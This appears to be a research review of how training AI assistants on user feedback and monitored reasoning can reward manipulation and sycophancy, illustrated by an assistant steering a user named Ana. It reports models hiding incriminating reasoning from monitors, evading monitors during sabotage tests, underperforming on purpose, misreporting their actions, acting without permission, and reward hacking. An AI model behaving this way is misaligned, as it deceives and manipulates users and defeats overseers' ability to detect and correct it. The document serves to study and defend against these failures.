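Baker and colleagues found that penalising the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning could remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour. The assistant can avoid the penalty by no longer steering Ana, but it then loses the approval that steering earns. It loses nothing if it keeps steering her and leaves out the sentence about her father, because Ana never reads the reasoning and the annotators rate only the reply. Training therefore favours this omission in the same way that it favours undetected lies, with the added difficulty that a model can drop an incriminating thought more easily than an action that earns reward.

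OpenAI responded with a policy of not grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning, and then broke it by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions (monitorability), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis.

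Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a problem at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's. A technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

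These accidents don't contradict Baker and colleagues' finding. A grader that accidentally sees the reasoning while scoring an answer probably puts much less pressure on it than a monitor designed to find and penalize signs of misbehavior there. OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline if the pressure is strong enough.

In September 2026 OpenAI made the policy part of a wider set of guidelines. The guidelines say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

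### Reasoning that gets harder to read anyway

Keeping graders away from the reasoning hasn't been enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in the same month, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

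Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A model that misbehaves less will also show fewer signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning, so cleaner reasoning in ordinary use could reflect better behaviour. But the adversarial tests show that clean reasoning from Astra would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was from the previous model.

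OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model must still write down long reasoning. Steering Ana takes very little reasoning, so the model may not write anything about it for a monitor to read.

Future models could leave less written reasoning to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. This architecture can do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow how a model reasons. They didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

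### A check that training never sees

If a developer adds a reasonably good check for manipulation to the reward, the check supplies a gradient, meaning a direction in which to change each weight in the model. But training then also rewards whatever fools the check, as happened with the weaker lie detectors. If the developer keeps the check out of training, its results are more trustworthy, but the model doesn't learn from them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

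A check outside training can still influence which model people use. A developer could train several versions of an assistant, one of them without users' thumbs-up ratings, then run the check on each and release the one that does best. Or it could use a bad result to find out what went wrong and fix the training data before the next run.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The tests prevented the release of a model that deferred less well, and they will presumably also help OpenAI decide which later run is good enough.

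Selection of this kind damages the check less than training does because it is much weaker. Choosing one of ten runs passes at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information from the check to the final model, whereas a reward passes on information about every reply in training. But the information adds up with each choice, and a check can become less reliable in two ways.

One is luck. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing. If a developer tries ten bad models, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

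$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

A pass is fairly good evidence on the first attempt but much weaker evidence after nine failures, and an outsider who hears only about the successful run can't tell which happened. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions would catch most lucky passes.

Fresh questions don't help if the check misses some kinds of steering. Suppose it detects exaggerated claims about a job but not remarks about what kind of person Ana is. After each failure, the developer reads the flagged replies and adjusts the training to make them rarer. Some adjustments will reduce steering in general, while others will only replace exaggeration with remarks about her character. Both kinds pass the check, and the developer keeps whichever passes. After enough rounds, this has the same effect as training on the check, only more slowly, and without breaking the rule against putting the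 check in the reward.

Developers can slow this down by recording how many runs they tried, looking at a pass or fail instead of individual replies, and holding back one check for a single use at the end. They can also have an outside group hold that check. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for Apollo Research, an evaluation group, to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company for four months. The claims it will assess include that training gave models no incentive for subversion, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. An outside group can use tests that the developer hasn't already used to choose models, at least the first time.

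OpenAI is giving such checks more weight. It measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its leaders have also proposed that the criteria for letting models pass a first agreed limit on capabilities should centre on monitorability, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Using the measure to decide whether a model can proceed keeps it out of the reward, but a company that needs a good score to proceed has a strong reason to keep trying until it gets one.

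For manipulation, a check between runs also has the advantage of not needing a label for each conversation, because trials with people can compare whole models. If one trial takes 2,000 participants, comparing five versions of an assistant would take 10,000, against the 600,000 needed to label 300 examples for a probe. Chance would still make the selected version look better than it is. If all five versions raised the share of people who move by 15 percentage points, the one with the smallest measured effect would on average appear to raise it by only about 12, and the smallest of twenty by about 11. A new trial of the chosen version, with another 2,000 participants, would correct this.

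## Randomised trials with people and what a comparison group reveals

Trials can compare whole assistants because chance decides who talks to which. Suppose a researcher finds people with job offers and flips a coin for each of them, so that about half get an AI's advice and the rest decide without it. Apart from luck, both groups contain the same share of timid people, of people with ill parents and of people who would have moved anyway. If 60% of the advised group choose to move and only 40% of the other group do, the advice is the likely cause of the difference. With $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ now standing for a person's choice with and without the advice, and a move counted as 1 and a stay as 0, the trial estimates

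$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2,$$

even though nobody has seen both choices for any one person.

### How many people changed their minds

It is tempting to conclude that the advice changed 20% of people's choices, but the true share could be much higher. Let $a$ be the share who would move either way, $b$ the share who move only with the advice, and $c$ the share who move only without it, because the advice puts them off. Then $a + b = 0.6$ and $a + c = 0.4$. The trial fixes the difference $b - c$ at 0.2. The share whose choice the advice changed is the sum,

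$$b + c = 1 - 2a,$$

and $a$ can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

| Move either way | Move only with the advice | Move only without it | Stay either way | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Every row produces the same 60% and 40%, so a larger trial would measure those two figures more exactly but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. If Ana was in the advised group and chose to go, the probability that the advice changed her choice is $b/0.6$, which could be anything from one third to 1. The researcher also can't tell whether the people who changed their minds would endorse the change.

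If a developer assumes that the advice never dissuades anyone from moving, then $c$ is zero and the answer is 20%. That assumption is plausible for a one-sided sales pitch but not for an assistant that adapts to each person. Suppose that 50 of 100 people lean towards moving and 50 towards staying, and that ten on each side would change their minds if left alone. Without advice, 50 people would move. An assistant that flatters everyone's first inclination stops all twenty from changing their minds, and 50 people still move. The trial would show no effect, although the assistant changed a fifth of the decisions.

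### Approval next to another outcome

Researchers learn more from a trial when they measure both how much people liked an assistant and some other outcome for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model either to take the person's side or to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people whose side it took were about one point more convinced they were right than the other group, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

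A developer who trained on those ratings would favour the flattering model. Whether that is bad for people depends on who was at fault, and nobody had independently judged the real quarrels. The other two experiments used imagined quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In these, 75% of people who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other party, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

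People's approval of an AI can also fade while their attachment to it grows. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the UK talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's activations to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the month, however, users of the warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended. They were also keener by the end to seek AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better.

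So ratings of single conversations, which developers usually train on, overstate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month. It is less clear which later measure developers should use instead, because someone who enjoys the assistant less but wants it more hasn't clearly endorsed or rejected it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. That figure is again a net difference, and no one can tell which of the 23 that person was.

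A comparison group can also make an apparent endorsement disappear. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. They rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't followed it, and their well-being had improved more.

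People in the comparison group who had followed tips about their hobbies reported much the same. Without that group, the answers from people who had discussed a personal problem would look like good evidence that they endorsed the advice and benefited from it. At follow-up, the two groups didn't differ in well-being, and right after the conversation those who had discussed a personal problem had felt slightly worse. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who tend to report following advice may also tend to report feeling better. A preference model trained on the followers' answers would have learned to reward advice for an improvement that a conversation about hobbies would also have brought.

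### What the comparison group was doing

The comparison groups in these trials also talked to an AI, so each trial measured the difference between two kinds of influence. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version. In the live chats, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The gap of one point could therefore come from the flattery, the criticism or both. The researchers report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This is a problem for the flat reply to Ana, since she might take a plain list of facts about the job as encouragement to accept it.

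The 75.6% figure from Luettgau and colleagues is also hard to interpret as influence. The hobby group received advice too, and 59.5% said they had followed it. Someone who was already going to see a doctor, and did, could truthfully report following the AI's advice to see one. Researchers would have to count all doctor visits in both groups, including those no one had advised, to find out how many the AI caused.

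*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds by text. For opinions about UK policies, the comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than that chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Someone who looked only at opinions before and after the AI conversations might attribute all of the 48% to the AI.

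A strong effect isn't necessarily manipulative. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. They conclude that its advantage came from supplying more information faster. That might be the sort of help Ana wanted when she asked about the job, but it might also be more information than anyone can check in the time.

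The speed limit illustrates a useful method of varying one ingredient and keeping the rest the same. A developer could send people the same reply with and without the phrase "the comfortable option", and test the rent figure separately in the same way. This would measure how much each influences people on average, but not which is improper.

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A donation is better evidence of influence than a change on an opinion scale, but researchers can't tell from it whether the donor will stand by the decision. They would have to ask the donor later, preferably after explaining how the AI had secured the donation.

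### Asking again after disclosure

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when people learn about manipulation as it happens. They had 488 people in the United States ask an AI for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The researchers had told the AI to push people towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money, and to hide that aim. For 238 of them, a notice after the AI's third reply warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies, and people could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. The other 250 talked to the same AI without the notice or labels.

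On a 100-point scale, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was pushing, and people with the labels moved 3.3. This supports the assumption that people who were manipulated will object once they learn how, which is the basis for using people's reactions as a measure of endorsement.

But neither group talked to an honest AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the labels being accurate. People might also turn against good advice if somebody labelled it manipulative. Suppose 70% of people who read the steering reply withdraw their approval when told that it steered them, and 50% of people who read the flat reply also withdraw theirs when told that it steered them. Only the 20-point difference can be attributed to the steering. A trial that used disclosure to measure endorsement would need this extra group, which means misleading some people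 about an honest assistant and telling them the truth afterwards.

The reaction also seems to depend on how and when people find out. At the end of the experiment, Smith and colleagues told both groups what the AI had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. The people who had seen the labels still rated the advice lower on all five questions, including whether they planned to act on it. They had also learned more about the AI's tactics, and the labels may have changed their conversations. Even so, a developer who used such ratings to measure endorsement would get different results from early and late disclosure.

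Disclosure can influence people in other ways too. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups during the study. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias made people give the advice too much weight, or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The content of the disclosure also matters. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but its flattery affected them just as much.

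In Ana's case, the hardest part would be writing the disclosure. In the experiment, the AI had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the labels came from that plan. The researchers had first tried to label replies from their text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored at most 0.11 against theirs. If Ana's assistant wrote "the comfortable option" out of habit, there was no plan to disclose. A researcher would have to guess how the reply swayed her, and reading that guess could make her regret a decision she would otherwise have stood by.

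People's reactions after disclosure are therefore more useful for comparing assistants than for labelling one person's decision. Both groups would need the same disclosure, written by someone with no stake in the result.

### Turning trials into training

Suppose a developer wants to reward an assistant when more people stand by their decisions after disclosure. For a policy $\pi$, the signal would be

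$$\hat{s}(\pi) = \bar{e}_{\pi} - \bar{e}_{\text{flat}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the share who stand by their decision in each randomly formed group. One group uses the assistant in training and the other gets only flat replies.

The number of people needed grows quickly as the differences get smaller. If roughly half of each group stand by their decision, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

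$$n \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

people. A difference of five percentage points takes about 1,570 people per group, two points about 9,800, and one point about 39,200. Late in training, when each update changes the assistant only slightly, the differences would probably be at the small end.

The developer would also have to wait for results. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks to see how far the appeal of a warm assistant would fall, and Ana may need longer to find out whether she likes the new city. A hundred rounds of training, each with a four-week follow-up, would take almost eight years. Those rounds would require about 314,000 people, even if five-point differences were enough.

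Some participants won't answer the questions at the end. In the four-week trial 89% finished, which is good for a study of that length. But if 60% of those who answered stood by their decision, the share among everyone who started could be from 53% to 64%. That 11-point range is wider than the five-point difference the developer was looking for. People who regret a decision may also be especially unwilling to talk about it.

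The need for consent rules out some of the most relevant trials. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor quarrels and told people afterwards that the AI's opinion had been assigned for the experiment. Luettgau and colleagues told people to treat the advice with caution and used a filter to replace replies flagged as harmful. These precautions are right, but they mean the trials measured mild influence on people who had some warning. Warning Ana that her assistant might steer her is already a kind of disclosure, but saying nothing would mean experimenting on her career without her agreement. She could agree to use one of several assistants without knowing which, but a developer shouldn't give her one it believes to be manipulative, so ethical trials would mostly cover assistants that their developers already think are acceptable.

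Each trial also produces a single number for a whole policy. A developer who learns that the new assistant did three points worse doesn't know whether the cause was the phrase, the order of the facts or something nobody has thought of.

A better design would vary many features at once. Luettgau and colleagues combined three instructions in all eight possible ways, so every person who got personal advice helped to measure the effect of all three. Giving the AI personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. A developer could randomise hundreds of features this way and train a model to predict how a given reply to a given request changes people's later endorsement on average. The model could score new replies immediately, without waiting for more participants.

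This is probably the most practical way to get a training signal from comparison groups. Unlike an ordinary preference model, it would learn from differences that the replies caused. But like the assessment system Tarsney proposed, it would be a proxy, and it could easily miss ways of steering people that hadn't come up in the trials.

The measurements would also go out of date. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. A developer who had tested only the cold and moderate versions would have predicted that the warmest would be the most engaging. Models also keep changing, and relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and published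 in November 2025. New trials can correct old estimates, but the developer may already have replaced the model by the time the follow-up results arrive.

### When the comparison group uses AI too

A comparison group that makes decisions without AI is already hard to find. A third of the participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support during the previous year. In the disclosure experiment, over half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily and only 0.6% never used it, though the researchers had recruited people interested in asking an AI for advice.

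Return to the trial in which 60% move with the AI's advice and 40% without it. If a share $u$ of the comparison group goes home and asks a similar assistant, the measured effect shrinks to

$$(1-u) \times 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If a third of the comparison group also gets the advice, the measured difference between the groups is about 13 points. If 90% get it, the difference is only 2 points, and the researcher needs about 9,800 people per group to detect it, compared with about 100 if nobody in the comparison group gets the advice. The difference shrinks because almost everyone in the trial decided with the advice, but someone who saw only the 2 points might conclude that the advice hardly matters.

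Researchers could pay people to avoid AI during a study. That would remove recent advice, but not what participants had picked up from years of earlier conversations with AI, or from a sister or manager who uses it. Records of decisions from before AI advice was common avoid this problem, but they come from a different job market.

A developer can still compare two assistants, for example by giving a new version to a random half of users first. The comparison shows which one has more influence, but it can't reveal influence that both exert. If the old and new versions each add 15 points to the share of people who move, the trial will show no difference. To detect that influence, the developer needs a reference assistant that is known not to steer people.

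## Evidence from deployed assistants on ratings, regret and preference models

Records from a deployed assistant have no comparison group, but they cover more people making real decisions than any trial could recruit, and some of those people rate the conversation afterwards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Who's in Charge?* to look for what they call disempowerment. Their data were about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

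They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them wrong ideas about which other roles would suit them. It might lead them to put job titles and pay ahead of the creative work they really care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their actual motives, and they send the letter unchanged. Ana's case is most like the second, since her assistant started with the salary and the promotion and left her father until last.

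### Measuring potential instead of harm

A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers couldn't check most conversations for actual disempowerment. They measured the potential for it instead, meaning whether the kind of conversation could disempower someone. They compare this to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health, which creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses that control.

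A small model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as debugging, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from automatic summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | How often severe | Most common form |
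|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 | Flattering agreement with what the user already believes |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Verdicts on other people's character |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | Complete scripts, such as messages to a partner |

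Severe cases of each kind were rarer than one in a thousand. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Low overall rates are not very reassuring about training, because in the simulated experiments with thumbs-up data, a model learned to target users who made up only 2% of the total.

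Disempowerment potential is not the same as manipulation. Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive; they asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. The value and action categories mostly record how much judgement people hand over, whatever the quality of the reply. Ana's conversation might rate as moderate for action distortion because her assistant gave her landlord notice and booked the van, but it would get the same rating if she had decided to go after reading the flat reply. Her steered reply might not count as reality distortion either, because the classifier's instructions exclude bad advice on subjective matters such as career choices.

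### Ratings and regret

Claude's users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and doing so shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds of distortion.

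The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Some users told Claude it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy. Others had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of actual reality distortion and 0.018% showed signs of actual action distortion. The classifier found no actual value judgement distortion. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since people can act on advice and never report what happened.

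Among the rated interactions, the three kinds of apparent harm had different results:

| Apparent harm | Thumbs-up rate | What the classifier had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | Above the baseline | The user took on or strengthened a false belief, or acted on it |
| Distorted value judgement | Well below the baseline | The user took on a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it |
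| Distorted action | Well below the baseline | The user acted because of the AI and regretted it, resented it or saw that it wasn't their own judgement |

The ratings partly reflect how each row is defined, as the last column shows, so they don't establish that people like being led until it harms them and then object unless they still hold the false belief. The third row would leave out anyone who sent a message that wasn't true to them and never noticed, and people who complain to an assistant about what it made them do will naturally tend to give it a thumbs down. In the first row, a distorted belief could count without any regret, and thanking Claude for the insight could serve as evidence of the distortion, which partly explains the high ratings.

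The value judgement row is the least reliable because the researchers couldn't find any true cases to check its classifier against during development.

The results do fit the simple explanation that ratings reflect harm only if the person notices it before rating. For Ana's regret to appear in such data, she would have to regret the move, connect it with the assistant's reply, go back to the same conversation, and say so before clicking the button. She seems more likely to click thumbs up on the day the assistant books the van.

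Regret also seems to have been too rare to change the overall result. The researchers looked for actual harm only in interactions they had already flagged for potential harm, so the flagged group includes the people who expressed regret, and its thumbs-up rate was still above the baseline. If, for example, 85% of people who notice nothing wrong give a thumbs up and everyone who notices a problem gives a thumbs down, the group's rate stays above the 79.8% baseline as long as fewer than about 6% notice a problem before rating.

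Developers could still try to learn from the regret that users report, but they would have to connect it with the reply that caused it. A user may complain days after Claude drafted a message, and the thumbs-down may then be attached to Claude's apology instead of the draft. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved chat models already in use, describes a related problem in which reward models trained on users' signals relied too much on how satisfied people had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest reply. Such a reward model could learn to recognise an unhappy user without learning what kind of advice makes users unhappy later.

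Sharma and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. People choose whether to rate, and may do so mostly when a conversation went notably well or badly. The classifiers are imperfect; in a check on 50 conversations, the main one matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The data cover only one company's assistant, and only one conversation at a time.

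Changes over time also complicate the comparison. The thumbs-up rate for all rated interactions rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later. Over the same period, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated data, for reasons the researchers can't identify. Flagged interactions therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, and people rated them exactly like other interactions in the same month, their thumbs-up rate would still be about one percentage point above the overall baseline.

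Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, which is the most important gap in this evidence. Disempowerment potential was more common among people who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it, and such people may rate it generously whatever it writes. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so topic alone doesn't explain it. But two users discussing relationships can still differ, since one may want Claude to confirm a suspicion about a partner while the other wants to think it over.

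### One request, many replies

A preference model can score several replies to the same request, so differences between users don't affect the comparison. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, such as one asking to be told what to do. They then instructed a smaller model to give disempowering answers and kept the 360 conversations in which it did so most reliably.

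Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, without that instruction, and Opus judged which replies supported disempowerment. The researchers picked the reply with the highest preference score from increasingly large sets of candidates, up to all 32. Picking from more candidates selects more strongly for what the preference model scores highly, much as longer training would.

For comparison, they also used two artificial selectors, one that always chose a disempowering reply if it could and one that always avoided them. If a share $p$ of the replies to some request is disempowering, then with $n$ candidates the two selectors end up with a disempowering reply with probability

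$$1-(1-p)^n \quad \text{and} \quad p^n.$$

With $p = 30\%$ and eight candidates, these are 94% and under 0.01%. A selector whose choices did not depend on disempowerment would stay at 30%.

The real preference model behaved much like that last selector. Choosing by its scores didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies, however many candidates it had. This makes the raw ratings look somewhat less alarming. A developer who trained directly on thumbs-up data might well reward disempowering conversations, but this preference model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies among replies to the same request. It also didn't reliably choose the better replies available, so it gave no useful signal in either direction, at least on these requests.

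An average near zero can also result from strong preferences that cancel out. The researchers print four pairs of replies in which the preference model gave the higher score to the one that Opus had marked as disempowering. In one pair, a user has a report due, laundry to do and no lunch yet, and asks the AI to just decide for them. Both replies tell the user to eat and then go back to the report. The first gives orders and scores 0.838. The second adds that the user knows their own situation better, asks what sounds doable, and scores −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would pick the first reply about 73% of the time.

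They wouldn't obviously be wrong. The user had decided to let somebody else set the order of an afternoon's chores, and the first reply acted on that decision, which is what deference requires. In another pair, a user has drafted a message to a roommate about late bills and begins to doubt whether to send it. The preferred reply tells them to send it and promises that they will feel relieved. The assistant is pushing somebody who has started to hesitate, and it's making a promise it can't support. Opus gave both the same label, but only the second looks much like what happened to Ana.

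Sharma and colleagues found another weakness in the labels. Opus sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". They want preference models to include empowerment explicitly as a training signal. If a developer built that signal from this grader, the easiest way for an assistant to score well would be to add the phrase. Ana's assistant could keep calling staying "the comfortable option" and then remind her that the choice was hers.

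The test was also narrow. The requests were synthetic and deliberately difficult, and all the replies came from a model that Anthropic had already trained. Reinforcement learning could produce replies that never appear among 32 samples.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company had changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

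OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more specific second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main check on sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

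Those are OpenAI's own early judgements, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can ship a sycophantic model after adding such a signal, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. OpenAI still considers the data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

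The failure of the tests is better documented. The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they mostly meant its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its launch checks, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the model based on the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

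The A/B test compared two assistants on the same kind of user, a comparison the Claude data lack. It still did not reveal the problem because it measured approval. If people prefer the flattering version, as they did in the randomised trials of sycophancy, a larger A/B test will only measure that preference more precisely.

OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.
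- It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to stop a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Before this, it had mostly used its deception evaluations to track progress.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would revise how it collected and used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

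The second change matters most here because it lets a tester's doubts overrule a high approval score. The last change is harder to assess because an assistant can earn long-term satisfaction, like high hindsight ratings, by making people content with whatever it talked them into. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI would prevent this.

### User feedback at other developers

Other developers have reported more visible failures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chat model to earn "Love" reactions, an emoji that users can attach to a reply. People often send one at the end of a friendly exchange, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% before this training to 2.0% when the developers gave the reactions a moderate weight and 2.8% when they gave them an aggressive one. Only the aggressive version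 repeated phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which the developers called reward hacking. They dealt with this by trying different weights until the side effects were acceptable.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports the same bias towards endings and two others. Users often skip the button when the assistant asks a clarifying question and click it once they get a concrete answer, so a model trained on the clicks scores long answers above clarifying questions. This would count against an assistant that asked Ana what mattered to her before giving advice. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies with the kind of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings from the kind of use instead of the quality of the reply.

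After an experiment failed, the developers concluded that models of users' signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept these models as a source of additional scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several replies and the developers train it on the best-ranked ones. This limits the damage because the model can't keep searching for replies that raise the score. But users' approval still affects which replies the model learns from, so a reply that steers and pleases users keeps some of its advantage.

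The developers could find these faults because the faults were countable. Anyone can search for "bye" or measure the length of a reply, and a developer who saw either figure rise would know that the model hadn't become more helpful. In the version with the moderate weight, "bye" had become almost three times as common, yet the developers saw no repetitive behaviour. If an assistant more often put the salary first and an ill parent last, no figure would show the change unless somebody had already thought to measure the order.

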